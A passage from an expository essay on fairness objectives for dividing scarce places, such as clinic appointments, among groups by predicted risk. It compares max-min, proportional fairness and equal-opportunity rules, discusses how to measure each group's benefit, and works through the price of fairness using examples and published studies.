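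With m groups, achievable equal opportunity yields at least 1/m of the highest possible total, provided that F lets the clinic combine a different rule for each group and scale down people's chances. If every group could have all the places at once, each would reach its achievable benefit. No group can do better than that under the total objective, so together the groups would have at least as many true positives as under that objective. This would take up to m times the real capacity, so the clinic divides everyone's chance of a place by m. Each group then gets exactly 1/m of its achievable benefit, which satisfies the requirement and yields at least 1/m of the highest total. The best rule that satisfies the requirement must do at least as well.

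In the clinic, this method would find 27 positives in A and 14 in B. The actual solution is better because it gives A's places only to people who score 0.50.

The guarantee doesn't depend on the groups' sizes, but it weakens as the number of groups grows. Bachmat and Livni Navon show that it can't be improved in general. In their example, the groups are the same size, everyone within a group has the same score, and one group's score is k times every other group's. Each group's achievable benefit is then proportional to its score, so the requirement gives everybody the same chance of a place. As k grows, the clinic finds a fraction of the highest possible total that falls towards 1/m, or a tenth if there are ten groups.

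### The gaps that remain

Critics can object that these compromises leave group B much worse off than group A, even though the two groups have equal base rates. Under proportional fairness, the predictor finds 35% of A's positives and only 14% of B's. With 700 places, it would find 85% of A's and 42.5% of B's. Under achievable equal opportunity, A's true-positive rate is still almost twice B's.

The objection is especially serious when the gap is the clinic's own fault. If the clinic lost its records on B, so that everyone in B scored 0.02, B's achievable benefit would fall from 28 positives to 2.8. The clinic could then satisfy achievable equal opportunity without changing how it divides the places, finding about 30.5 positives in A and 1.6 in B. Proportional fairness would also leave the division unchanged. Both rules stop the clinic from giving all of B's places to A, but unlike max-min,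 neither gives B extra places to make up for the missing information.

Supporters can reply that a group's results should be judged against what is possible for that group. Krishnaswamy and colleagues defend this "best-effort" approach with an example of two groups, one of which is harder to classify. Only two classifiers are available. Equalized odds requires the one that is worse for the easier group, even though the harder group's overall accuracy is the same under both.

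The reply is weaker in the clinic, because moving places to B does help B's patients. The case for compromise there depends on how many positives are lost in A for each one gained in B. If the clinic switched from proportional fairness to max-min, it would find 6 more positives in B and 15 fewer in A. Someone could believe that B's patients have a stronger claim and still think this loss to A is too large.

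A clinic that finds the remaining gap too large can raise α. *Fair Influence Maximization* (2020), which applies a version of the family to choosing influencers in a social network, suggests letting users decide how large a gap they will tolerate and setting the parameter to match. A clinic that will accept a difference of 10 percentage points between the true-positive rates would set α to about 2. Choosing α this way also answers much of the complaint that it has no meaning of its own, because people can discuss the gap instead.

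Limiting the gap directly, instead of choosing α, can leave both groups worse off when the clinic can't use separate cutoffs. In that case, a limit of one percentage point left the clinic with 8.7 positives in A and 7.7 in B. An alpha-fair objective never selects a rule when another is better for both groups, because it rises whenever every group's benefit rises. However high the clinic set α, it would find at least 42 positives in total, but it couldn't reduce the gap below 4.7 points.

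## What should count as a group's benefit

An objective that compares groups needs a measure of each group's benefit. The count version of max-min uses true positives per member, and it can lead to a different rule from the rate version when the groups' base rates differ. The clinic has not had to choose between the two versions so far because both of its groups have a base rate of 2%.

### Halving the risks in group B

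Suppose every risk in B is halved. B's 200 highest scorers now score 0.10, the next 800 score 0.025 and the other 4,000 score 0.0025. B therefore contains 50 positives, while A still has 100. The clinic still has 140 places.

Finding one more positive now takes 2 places in A and 10 in B. Under the count version, the clinic gives about 23 places to A and 117 to B, and expects to find 11.7 positives in each group, which is 11.7% of A's positives and 23.3% of B's.

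Under the rate version, raising the true-positive rate by one percentage point takes 2 places in A and 5 in B, where one point is half a positive. The clinic therefore gives 40 places to A and 100 to B, and finds 20% of each group's positives, which is 20 in A and 10 in B.

Halving B's risks doesn't change the division under the rate version, because it halves both the positives the clinic finds in B and the total positives in B. Under the count version, the clinic moves about 17 more places to B, which has become healthier.

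Bachmat and Livni Navon use the count version and describe it as a design choice. They think it better represents what most programmes with limited resources try to increase, such as the number of patients diagnosed or talented children admitted.

### Who has a claim to the benefit

Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) provide a term for describing this disagreement in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*. They call the feature that separates people with different moral claims to a benefit a "claim differentiator". In the rate version this feature is y, since only positives have a claim to the benefit. The count version has no claim differentiator, so every member of a group has the same claim.

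The rate version fits a common view of medical need. *Fairness and Utilization in Allocating Resources with Uncertain Demand* (2019) considers how to divide doctors among regions when the number of sick people in each is uncertain. It defines a division as fair if a sick person has the same chance of getting a doctor in every region. *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems* (2018) uses a similar standard, which it calls equal "discovery probability".

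Under the count version, a positive in A is half as likely to get an appointment as a positive in B. She could complain that her chance is lower only because more people in her group are ill. The complaint becomes stronger as the base rates move apart. If B's risks were a tenth of their original level, the clinic would give B about 135 of the 140 places, and would find 27% of B's positives and less than 3% of A's.

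One argument for the count version starts from people who do not yet know whether they are positives. A random group member's chance of both needing a place and getting one equals the group's true positives per member. Under the rate version, this chance is 0.4% in A and 0.2% in B. However, a member of B is also less likely to need help, so it is not obvious that she should mind the lower chance.

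The count version is more persuasive when a low base rate is itself a disadvantage. Suppose the 140 places are loans, and positives are people who would repay. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, point out that employers who discriminate against disabled people can make it harder for them to repay a loan, and that equal opportunity does not capture this unfairness. If B has half as many positives as A for a reason like this, a lender that follows the rate version will make 20 successful loans in A and 10 in B, and the two groups will count as equally well served. Under the count version, the lender would have to make as many successful loans in B as in A.

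The choice between the two versions therefore depends partly on whether being a positive is good or bad luck. In a clinic, positives are people with an illness, so the group with fewer of them is already better off. In lending or education, positives are often people with good prospects, and the group with fewer may have had worse schools or jobs.

### What a group gains and what it still lacks

If being a positive is bad luck, even the rate version may do too little for the group with more positives. With 40 places for A and 100 for B, the clinic misses 80 positives in A and 40 in B. It could instead minimise the larger of the two groups' numbers of missed positives per member.

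| What the clinic equalises | Places for A | Places for B | Found in A | Found in B | Missed in A | Missed in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives per member | 23.3 | 116.7 | 11.7 | 11.7 | 88.3 | 38.3 |
| True-positive rates | 40 | 100 | 20 | 10 | 80 | 40 |
| Missed positives per member | 120 | 20 | 52 | 2 | 48 | 48 |

The third rule gives A most of the places, although B is the group the model predicts badly. It also happens to find 54 positives, the most any rule can find here.

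Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues (2022) prove in *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* that this kind of conflict is unavoidable when groups differ in how much they have to gain on average. No policy can then equalise both the groups' gains over a minimal baseline and their shortfalls from the best possible outcome. In the clinic, the positives found and the positives missed add up to all the positives in a group, so two groups of equal size that match on both must have the same base rate.

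The same policy can favour one group when judged by gains and the other when judged by shortfall. Under the rate version, for example, the clinic finds more positives in A and also misses more there. Mashiat and colleagues found a similar disagreement in records from a regional system of services for homeless people, where the choice of measure determined whether the actual allocation favoured households with children or those without. Their result depends on the accuracy of their estimates of how likely each household was to return to homelessness after each service.

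According to *Fair Allocation with Initial Utilities* (2026), most research on fair allocation judges how resources are divided and ignores where people started, but many real decision-makers want people to end up equally well off. One example is ARMMAN, an Indian organisation that runs mobile health programmes for new mothers and can make only a limited number of calls each week.

Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, apply this idea to medicine. Their measure starts from the share of a group without the disease and adds the benefit of treatment. A group with more disease starts lower, so maximising the lowest value directs help towards it. They tested the measure on lung cancer screening with data on 480,488 people in Britain, limiting scans to 3% of the population. Among the efficient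 choices of cutoffs, the result varied by the equivalent of 4.2 healthy people per 10,000 for the most deprived fifth of people, but by only 0.8 for the whole population.

### Worst-group error

Earlier research on max-min prediction mostly measured how badly a model did for each group rather than how many people it helped. Martinez and colleagues, for example, minimised the highest average loss of any group on tasks such as classifying skin lesions and predicting deaths in intensive care.

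For the population as a whole, minimising the loss at a fixed capacity is the same as maximising true positives. This is not true when the clinic compares groups. Let πᵢ be group i's base rate, sᵢ its selection rate and Tᵢ its true positives per member. If a missed positive costs a and a wasted place costs b, the group's loss per member is

aπᵢ + bsᵢ − (a + b)Tᵢ.

The first two terms are constant in the corresponding formula for the whole population. In the group formula, the first term differs between groups when their base rates differ, and the second changes whenever the clinic moves places from one group to another. A group can therefore have the larger loss because it contains more positives, or because it receives more places and so wastes more of them.

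The division again depends on how bad a miss is compared with a wasted place. In the original clinic, minimising the larger loss gives A about 29 places if a miss is ten times as bad and 117 if the two errors are equally bad, whereas A gets 40 under both the count and rate versions. If B's risks are halved and a miss is ten times as bad, A gets all 140 places, but its loss is still larger than B's, at 546 compared with 500.

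*Rawlsian Fair Adaptation of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Shah, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) divides each group into its positives and its negatives. Its "Rawls classifier" minimises the highest error rate among these subgroups, so good results for a group's many negatives can't offset bad results for its few positives. The paper proves that, unless the classifier gives everyone the same answer, the highest error rate occurs in at least one subgroup of positives and at least one of negatives.

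This balance is impossible when places are very scarce. The original clinic would need at least 1,450 places to reach it. With 140 places, it can wrongly select at most 2.9% of either group's negatives, but it must miss at least 80% of the positives in one of the groups. The highest error rate is then always a miss rate, so minimising it is the same as applying the rate version of max-min.

Another problem with comparing losses is that some groups are harder to predict than others. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) gives an example where a single model predicts the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota from their ages. Knowing age could improve predictions about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers. Minimising the largest gap between a group's loss and the lowest loss possible for that group produced a model that achieved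 82% of the possible improvement for non-white workers. However, its predictions for white workers were worse than guessing the average.

Han and colleagues propose maximising the lowest share of its possible improvement that any group receives. Under this rule, both groups received 57% of their possible improvement. The rule is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which also underlies achievable equal opportunity. Like the rate version, it is unaffected when every risk in a group falls by the same proportion. If B's risks were halved, the clinic would still give about 61 places to A and 79 to B.

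### Harm to people who do not need a place

The count and rate versions ignore any harm to people who get a place they do not need. Ignoring it doesn't matter to a clinic that only cares about totals, if every unneeded place does the same harm, but the harm can fall mostly on one group. Under the count version with B's risks halved, about 105 of the 117 people selected in B would not benefit, compared with about 12 in A.

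An unnecessary conversation with a specialist may waste only a patient's afternoon, but an unnecessary drug or biopsy can injure the patient. If an unneeded place does more than a ninth as much harm as a needed place does good, each place given to someone in B who scores 0.10 makes B worse off on average. A rule meant to help B would then harm it, and the clinic would do best for B by giving it no places.

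Baumann and colleagues describe a case like this, in which a new drug cures cancer but has serious side effects for some patients. They assume that a patient loses the equivalent of 0.4 years of healthy life without the drug, 0.8 years with the drug and side effects, and nothing with the drug and no side effects. The drug is worth taking only if the chance of avoiding side effects is at least 50%. The hospital already treats everyone above that level, but minority patients are less likely to reach it. If the hospital treated the same share of both groups, it would have to include minority patients whom the drug would harm on average. The same could happen under max-min if the hospital counted only successful treatments. To avoid this, the researchers keep the max-min principle but include the side effects in each group's benefit.

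Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues propose a measure that does this with a penalty for false positives. If t is the risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile, each false positive cancels t/(1 − t) of a true positive. For a diabetes prevention programme they set t at 15%, which makes the penalty about 0.18. They compared a prediction model with enrolling a random 5% of people. Random enrolment narrowed the gap between Asian and white participants, but only by making both groups worse off. The model narrowed the gap further and benefited both groups.

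### When the recorded outcome is wrong

All of these measures also depend on y being correct. Martinez and colleagues state this assumption and limit their method to problems in which discrimination has not affected the recorded outcomes.

Suppose B is as ill as A, with 100 positives, but half of them were never diagnosed. If the missing diagnoses are random, the records will show half the true risk at every score. The clinic will then see the same figures as in the example with halved risks, and it can't tell from them whether B is healthier or has worse records.

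The rate version works well here. The clinic gives 40 places to A and 100 to B, and finds 20 true positives in each group, although it records only 10 of those in B. Under the count version it would find 11.7 true positives in A and 23.3 in B. Equalising missed positives would find 52 in A and 4 in B, so the measure that most helps a group with more illness is the least helpful to a group whose illness goes unrecorded.

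Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove a related result for classifiers without a capacity limit. In their model, some positives in a disadvantaged group are randomly missing from the data or recorded as negatives. The most accurate classifier on the biased data could then reject the whole group. But among classifiers with equal true-positive rates across groups, the most accurate one on the biased data is the best classifier for the true outcomes. The proof requires the groups to have equal true base rates, the disadvantaged group to be small enough and the outcomes not to be too noisy.

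Random errors are the easy case. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra-care programmes. The programmes were for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, which automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for the programme. At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

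The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so checking its calibration against costs would have revealed little wrong. The problem was that Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers attribute this gap to unequal access to care and to patients' experiences with the health system. They estimated that removing the difference in health between Black and White patients at the cutoff would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

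They also trained new models on the same data to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the model that predicted total cost, and 26.7% under the one that predicted chronic conditions. The choice of outcome can therefore affect the allocation as much as the choice of fairness objective.

Max-min would not have solved this problem. If the hospital had defined positives as patients with high costs, a max-min rule would have found more high-cost patients in the worse-served group, but it would not have counted sick patients whose care had been cheap. The rate version has the same weakness, because the patients it misses are not a random sample of those in need. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems assume the sickest patients will benefit most from extra care. Even an accurate measure of illness may not identify the people a place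 would help.

Collecting more data on the worse-served group can leave it worse off if the recorded outcomes are biased. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) compared leaving a disadvantaged group out of the training data with recording its outcomes wrongly. Leaving the group out had no clear effect on fairness when the outcomes were accurate. When the outcomes were even fairly weakly biased, the group could do better if the model was trained without its data. A clinic that wants to improve its records on B should therefore check how doctors reach their diagnoses before it adds more patients.

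### Choosing a measure

For a clinic that treats an illness, the rate version is usually better. It does not give a group more places for being healthier, and it still works if some diagnoses are missing at random. But a clinic that aims to reduce differences in health, and has reliable figures on how common the illness is in each group, has good reason to compare missed positives instead.

The count version suits programmes that select for promise, such as scholarships and research grants, when a group has fewer positives because of earlier disadvantages. It is also easier to check afterwards. A university learns which scholarship students graduate, but not how many rejected applicants would have graduated with a scholarship, so it can count its true positives but only estimate its true-positive rate.

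Worst-group error is a better measure when places aren't scarce and both kinds of mistake hurt the person concerned, as when a model helps diagnose every patient. If places are scarce and treatment can do serious harm, the clinic should subtract that harm from each group's benefit, whichever version it uses. If the recorded outcome is only a stand-in for need, as costs were for illness, the clinic should find a better outcome to predict before choosing between the measures.

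## How many true positives the max-min objective costs

The clinic usually has to accept a lower total to help the group it serves worst, whichever measure of benefit it chooses. In the original clinic, where both groups have a base rate of 2%, it finds 58 positives under the total objective and 40 under max-min. In other populations, max-min can lose almost none or almost all of the positives that the total objective would find, depending mainly on how much better the score works in one group than in the other.

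### Two ways to state the loss

The price of fairness compares the best total that any rule in F can reach with the best total among the rules that meet a fairness requirement. Let F′ be the rules in F that meet it, and let every rule have capacity c. Bachmat and Livni Navon define the price as a ratio,

max { E[h(x)y] : h ∈ F } / max { E[f(x)y] : f ∈ F′ },

and as a difference,

max { E[h(x)y] : h ∈ F } − max { E[f(x)y] : f ∈ F′ }.

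For max-min, F′ is the set of max-min rules. If several rules tie, the price of fairness is calculated from the one with the highest total. In the clinic, the ratio is 58/40, or 1.45, and the difference is 18 true positives among 10,000 people, or 0.0018 per person. A third form divides the loss by the highest possible total, which gives 31% here. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) uses this form and credits the term "price of fairness" to a 2011 paper by Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis.

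The ratio and the difference can leave very different impressions, because the ratio has no upper limit while the difference can't exceed c. A clinic can't find more positives than it has places, so if 1% of people can have a place, even a rule that finds nobody loses at most 0.01 true positives per person.

All three forms count only recorded positives. Goethals and colleagues call the assignment of costs an inherently political action, and warn that any estimate assumes the recorded outcomes are correct. Suppose B's recorded risk were only half its true risk, so that people who score 0.20 really have a 40% chance of being positive. The clinic would then find 66 positives with the division it uses under the total objective and 60 with the max-min division, a real loss of 6, although its records would still show a loss of 18.

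### What each objective costs the clinic

The table shows how many true positives each objective gives up with 140 places. The last two rules apply when the clinic can't use separate cutoffs and can't give a higher scorer a smaller chance than a lower scorer.

| Objective | Positives found | Found in the worse-served group | Positives lost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 58 | 8 | 0 | 1.00 |
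| Proportional fairness | 49 | 14 | 9 | 1.18 |
| Demographic parity | 49 | 14 | 9 | 1.18 |
| Achievable equal opportunity | 46.3 | 15.8 | 11.7 | 1.25 |
| Max-min | 40 | 20 | 18 | 1.45 |
| Equal opportunity | 40 | 20 | 18 | 1.45 |
| Equalized odds | 28 | 14 | 30 | 2.07 |
| Max-min, no separate cutoffs | 42 | 18.7 | 16 | 1.38 |
| Equal opportunity, no separate cutoffs | 7.2 | 3.6 | 50.8 | 8.1 |

Equalized odds is a poor choice, because the clinic could find 21 more positives with proportional fairness without finding fewer in B. Restricting the cutoffs slightly reduces the number of true positives lost under max-min, since the clinic can no longer favour B as much, but it makes the loss under exact equality very large.

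Moving from the total objective to max-min lowers the total by 1.5 for each extra true positive in B. This loss is the same for the first six as for the last six, because everyone who loses a place scores 0.50 and everyone who gains one scores 0.20. If scores varied continuously, the first few replacements would lower the total very little, because the clinic would begin by replacing people just above the shared cutoff with people just below it.

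The price also depends on the number of places:

| Places | Found under the total objective | Found under max-min | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 28.6 | 1.75 |
| 140 | 58 | 40 | 1.45 |
| 300 | 90 | 81.8 | 1.10 |
| 700 | 130 | 113.3 | 1.15 |
| 1,500 | 170 | 161.0 | 1.06 |

The loss from max-min is greatest when places are scarcest, because the clinic then has to take them from people with a 50% chance of benefiting. The ratio rises again at 700 places because the next people in A score 0.10 and those in B score 0.05, which also widened the gap between the groups under the total objective.

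### Why the less predictable group gets more places

Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that, when one group has tail dominance over another, a max-min rule selects at least as large a share of the dominated group as of the dominant one. Because A has tail dominance, the person at each percentile near the top of A scores at least as high as the person at the same percentile of B. At the 99th percentile, for example, the scores are 0.50 in A and 0.20 in B. If the clinic selected the top 1% of each group, it would find at least as many positives per member in A as in B. To equalise positives per member, it has to select at least as large a share of B as of A.

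The proof assumes the conditions under which max-min makes benefits equal, and that the dominance covers every score above the two groups' thresholds. The theorem ensures the second condition by requiring each group to have enough people at or above the level t₀ to fill all the places. The clinic meets this requirement with 100 places but not with 140, because only 100 people in A score 0.20 or more. The conclusion still holds with 140 places, because the max-min thresholds are 0.50 and 0.20 and A dominates from 0.20 upward.

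Max-min therefore goes further than demographic parity, which would stop at equal shares. Within each group the clinic serves the highest scorers first, so each further place it moves from A to B loses at least as many true positives as the one before. If A gets the larger share under the total objective, max-min must lose at least as many true positives as demographic parity. In the clinic, max-min loses 18 and demographic parity loses 9.

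Bachmat and Livni Navon also prove that when the gap between the groups' tails is large enough, the dominated group gets strictly more places and the loss is above zero. For two groups of equal size, they give a lower bound on the difference in true positives. This bound grows with the gap between the tails and the spread of the scores, and it is larger when the less predictable group has a lower cutoff.

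This lower bound shows that there is a loss, but it is a poor estimate of how large the loss is. Suppose there are places for 6% of the population, A's tail is one percentage point larger than B's at every relevant score, and B's cutoff is 0.30. Suppose also that every score interval 0.01 wide contains less than 0.25% of each group. The guaranteed loss is then about 0.13 true positives per 10,000 people, in a programme that finds at least 180.

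### A ratio with no upper limit

Suppose the clinic has a perfect score for group A and no information about individuals in group B. Each group still has 5,000 members, of whom 100 are positives. A's positives score 1 and its other members score 0, while everyone in B scores 0.02. There are 100 places.

Under the total objective, the clinic gives all 100 places to positives in A and finds 100 true positives. Under max-min, it must find the same number in each group. Finding one positive takes 1 place in A and 50 in B, so 100 places are enough to find 100/51, or about 1.96, in each group. The clinic then finds about 3.9 in total, and the total objective finds about 25.5 times as many. Switching to max-min reduces A's true positives by about 98 and increases B's by about 2.

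The same calculation works for any base rate b, if the groups are equal in size and there are no more places than A has positives. One positive in each group takes 1 + 1/b places, so each place yields 2b/(1 + b) positives instead of 1. The ratio is therefore

(1 + b) / (2b).

It is about 250 at a base rate of 0.2% and grows without limit as positives become rarer. It is the same for equal opportunity, because the base rates are equal.

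Under proportional fairness, the clinic would give 50 places to each group and find 50 positives in A and 1 in B. The total of 51 is just over half of the maximum, consistent with the rule's guarantee. The clinic would find only about one fewer positive in B than under max-min.

The clinic can't tell which of B's patients need an appointment, so under max-min it would take appointments from 98 people who certainly need them and give nearly all of them to people who don't. Only 2 would go to patients in B who need them. Those 2 patients matter as much as anyone else, but helping them means missing 49 times as many others. A supporter of max-min could say that B's members are entitled to an equal chance of being found however many others are missed, but that is hard to accept here.

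### What limits the ratio in practice

The ratio can be very large only when both positives and places are rare. If F includes a lottery among everyone, the clinic can always give each group a true-positive rate of c. A rule chosen by the rate version of max-min gives every group at least that rate, so it produces at least cb true positives per member of the population, where b is now the overall base rate. No rule can produce more true positives per member than there are places (c) or positives (b). The ratio is therefore at most 1 divided by the larger of b and c. This limit is 50 in the clinic and 2 in a programme where half of the applicants are positives.

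A closer limit comes from comparing how many positives the clinic could find in each group if that group received every place. Suppose the groups are equal in size, and benefit means true positives per member. Measure positives in units of the most the clinic could find in A, so that A's maximum is 1 and B's is m, which is no more than 1. Suppose the clinic finds x in A and y in B under the total objective, with x at least as large as y. It could choose at random between that rule and the rule that gives B everything. With the right probabilities it would find xm/(m + x − y) in each group, and max-min must do at least as well for both. The ratio is therefore at most

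(x + y)(m + x − y) / (2xm).

This is largest when x is 1 and y is m/2, which gives

(2 + m)² / (8m).

If y is larger than x, the ratio can't exceed 1.125, which is lower still unless m is 1.

| B's maximum as a share of A's (m) | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.125 |
| 0.80 | 1.23 |
| 0.52 (the clinic) | 1.53 |
| 0.10 | 5.5 |
| 0.02 (no information about B) | 25.5 |

When the maximum number of true positives the clinic could find is the same in groups A and B, the max-min objective loses at most a ninth of the total. The loss is large only when B's maximum is a small fraction of A's. The clinic can calculate both maxima from its scores before it chooses an objective, so it can see how large the loss could be.

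*Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* finds a similar pattern for a version of max-min that first divides each party's benefit by the most that party could achieve. The share of total benefit lost tends to rise as these maxima become more unequal, and is largest when one party could achieve a great deal and all the others very little. When two parties have equal maxima, proportional fairness reduces the total benefit by at most 6.7%.

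Dividing each group's true positives by the maximum it could get greatly reduces the worst case. The clinic with no information about B would then give 50 places to each group, so that each gets half of its own maximum, and would find 51 positives instead of 3.9. Achievable equal opportunity uses the same idea, and with two groups the highest possible total is never more than twice the total it finds. The large ratios arise because ordinary max-min requires equal results even when equal effort would produce very unequal ones.

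### Simulated scores

Bachmat and Livni Navon measured the loss of true positives in two simulations with groups of equal size. In the first, described earlier, the groups have equal base rates and there are places for 1% of the population. The ratio for max-min was about 1.45, which happens to match the clinic's. Max-min gave slightly more than a quarter of the places to the group with the more widely spread scores.

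The paper reports that the total objective, proportional fairness and max-min found 1.6, 1.3 and 1.1 positives per 1,000 people. These figures should be per 10,000, since the true positives per person were 0.00016, 0.00013 and 0.00011. The stated total of 23 positives per 1,000 people should also be per 10,000.

The second simulation had places for 15% of the population, and one group had a higher average score and a smaller variance than the other.

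| Objective | True positives per person | Found per 10,000 people | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.00117 | 11.7 | 1.00 |
| Proportional fairness | 0.001124 | 11.2 | 1.04 |
| Max-min | 0.00108 | 10.8 | 1.08 |

The second group received less than 20% of the places under the total objective and 57% under max-min. Switching to max-min therefore moved more than a third of all places but reduced true positives by only about 8%.

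The smaller loss of true positives can't be attributed to the larger capacity alone, because the two simulations used different scores. In the first, the only difference between the groups was an information gap. The settings of the second imply base rates of about 0.50% and 0.24%, so the favoured group dominated mainly because it had more positives. Neither simulation used real data, so they illustrate how the loss can vary but don't show how large it usually is.

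### Costs measured on real data

Goethals and colleagues measured how much equal opportunity and demographic parity reduce precision, the share of selected people who are positives, on six datasets. By their Proposition 1, the rate version of max-min also equalises true-positive rates, so the equal-opportunity results apply to it too. They trained a model on part of each dataset, then selected the same number of people from a separate part in two ways, by highest score and with a cutoff for each group. They compared the precision of the two methods at selection rates from 1% to 100%. The table gives the average loss of precision over these rates.

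| Dataset and positive outcome | Base rate | AUC, advantaged group | AUC, disadvantaged group | Average loss, equal opportunity | Average loss, demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: income above $50,000 | 23.9% | 0.887 | 0.871 | 0.009 | 0.025 |
| Compas: low risk of reoffending | 52.1% | 0.797 | 0.793 | 0.014 | 0.026 |
| Dutch census: high-level occupation | 47.6% | 0.884 | 0.914 | 0.007 | 0.028 |
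| Law: passing the bar exam | 89.0% | 0.847 | 0.858 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| CelebA: wearing earrings in a photograph | 20.7% | 0.931 | 0.969 | 0.009 | 0.069 |
| Fitzpatrick17K: skin cancer in an image | 13.7% | 0.829 | 0.814 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

The average loss of precision from equal opportunity was never more than 1.4 percentage points. Demographic parity lost more in every dataset, whereas in the clinic equal opportunity loses more. In five of the datasets, the groups' base rates differed by about 20 to 30 percentage points, which increases the precision lost by equalising selection rates. The information gaps were small, with the model's AUC at most 0.016 lower for the disadvantaged group and higher for that group in three datasets.

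The researchers then changed the Adult data to see what determines the loss of true positives. Adding random noise to everyone's features made the model less accurate but reduced the loss from equal opportunity, because the groups' results moved closer together. Adding noise only to the disadvantaged group increased the loss from both requirements, much faster for equal opportunity. Because this second experiment deliberately creates an information gap, it is the study's best evidence for the mechanism behind the clinic's loss. Shrinking the disadvantaged group reduced the loss, since fewer places had to move.

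An earlier study reached a more optimistic conclusion. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, examined four programmes with fixed numbers of places:

- mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of returning to jail in Johnson County, Kansas
- safety inspections of rental housing in San Jose, California
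- support for 10,000 students at risk of dropping out in El Salvador
- help for 1,000 school projects at risk of missing their targets on the crowdfunding site DonorsChoose

Before any adjustment, the true-positive rate in the mental health programme was about 50% higher for White people than for others, and the gap among the Salvadoran students was larger still. The researchers chose cutoffs for each group on one set of data and tested them on later data. The gaps narrowed substantially, and precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any programme.

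The result is evidence against the assumption that fairness must sacrifice many true positives, but it covers only four programmes. Rodolfa and colleagues say the loss could be larger where the features predict the outcome much less well for some groups. They also suggest that scarcity may help to keep the loss small, because many positives lie just above and just below a high cutoff, so a small change in the cutoffs may be enough to equalise the rates.

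Goethals and colleagues agree only in part. They find the cost negligible at very low selection rates when the base rate is much higher than the selection rate and the model is good enough. But in four of their six datasets, the loss in precision was highest at low selection rates. The clinic doesn't meet the first condition because its base rate of 2% is only slightly above its capacity of 1.4%.

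### How small averages fit with an unlimited worst case

The loss always equals the number of places that move multiplied by the average difference in risk between the people who lose them and the people who gain them. In the clinic, 60 places move from people with a 50% chance of benefiting to people with a 20% chance, so the loss is 60 × 0.3 = 18 true positives. With perfect information about A and none about B, about 98 places move and the difference is 0.98, so the loss is 96.

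In the Kansas programme, one percentage point of precision is 5 people out of 500. If equalising the rates had reassigned 100 places, the people who lost them could have been at most 5 percentage points more likely to be positives than those who gained them. The studies are consistent with the proof, because closing a large gap in true-positive rates loses few true positives when the next people in line in the worse-served group have nearly the same risk as those they replace, and very many when the model can't find such people.

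Goethals and colleagues use the same reasoning to bound the loss of true positives. The share of the population that loses a place can't exceed the capacity, the share left without a place, or the smallest group's share of the population. Dividing the smallest of these three by the base rate gives an upper bound on the loss in overall recall. This bound is most useful when one group is small or almost everyone gets a place. It is loose for the clinic, where dividing 1.4% by the 2% base rate allows a loss of 70 percentage points, but recall actually falls from 29% to 20%.

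Averaging over selection rates also hides the losses that matter most when places are scarce. Few of the hundred rates are as low as the clinic's, and the loss is zero when everyone is selected. If we repeat the averaging for the clinic, max-min lowers precision by only about 0.005, less than in four of the six datasets. Yet with 140 places, it lowers precision from 41% to 29%. Even the case with no information about B, where the ratio is 25.5 with 100 places, has an average loss of only about 0.034. A clinic should therefore measure the loss at its actual capacity.

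### More places or better data

A clinic that adopts max-min can try to make up the true positives it loses. Goethals and colleagues suggest that a health service could expand screening until it finds as many cases as before. They point out that adding resources for a disadvantaged group is often politically easier than taking them from others.

The clinic needs 7 places to find one positive in each group, so it would need 203 places, 63 (45%) more than it has, to find 29 in each and restore the total of 58. Group A would still be worse off, because the clinic finds 50 of its positives under the total objective. Finding 50 in each group would take 500 places, 100 for A and 400 for B.

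When the score is poor, adding places in this way can require a very large number of them. Goethals and colleagues show that achieving equal opportunity without taking places from anyone could require selecting the whole disadvantaged group. For example, if the clinic had perfect information about A and none about B, it would have to see all 5,000 people in B to match the 100 positives found in A.

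The alternative is to improve the score with better data on B. If B's scores were as good as A's, the clinic would find 70 positives with its existing 140 places. With the current scores, it would need 245 places to find 70 under max-min, 105 more than it has.

Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, give a general way to make this comparison. They consider an agency that tries to find the people with the worst outcomes, such as long-term unemployment, but can screen only some of the population. They measure success by the share of these people the agency finds, and define the prediction-access ratio as the gain from screening more people divided by the gain from predicting better. The agency should expand screening if the cost of screening more people, divided by the cost of predicting better, is below this ratio.

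In their mathematical model, more screening usually helps more than an equally large increase in R², the share of variation in outcomes that the predictor explains. This holds for small changes when R² is between 0.15 and 0.85 and the agency can screen no more people than it is trying to find. Data on hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers supported the main results. Better prediction matters most when the predictor explains almost nothing or almost everything, so a group with nearly useless records may gain a lot from even a little information.

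"Equally large" means that one percentage point of capacity counts the same as one point of R², but for the clinic one point of capacity is 100 appointments, a 71% increase. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also treat the population as a single group, so their ratio leaves out what A's patients gain under max-min when better data on B frees places for them. The clinic should improve B's records first if doing so costs less than 105 appointments, counting only the years for which the new data would remain useful.

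## Whether Rawls's theory of justice supports the objective

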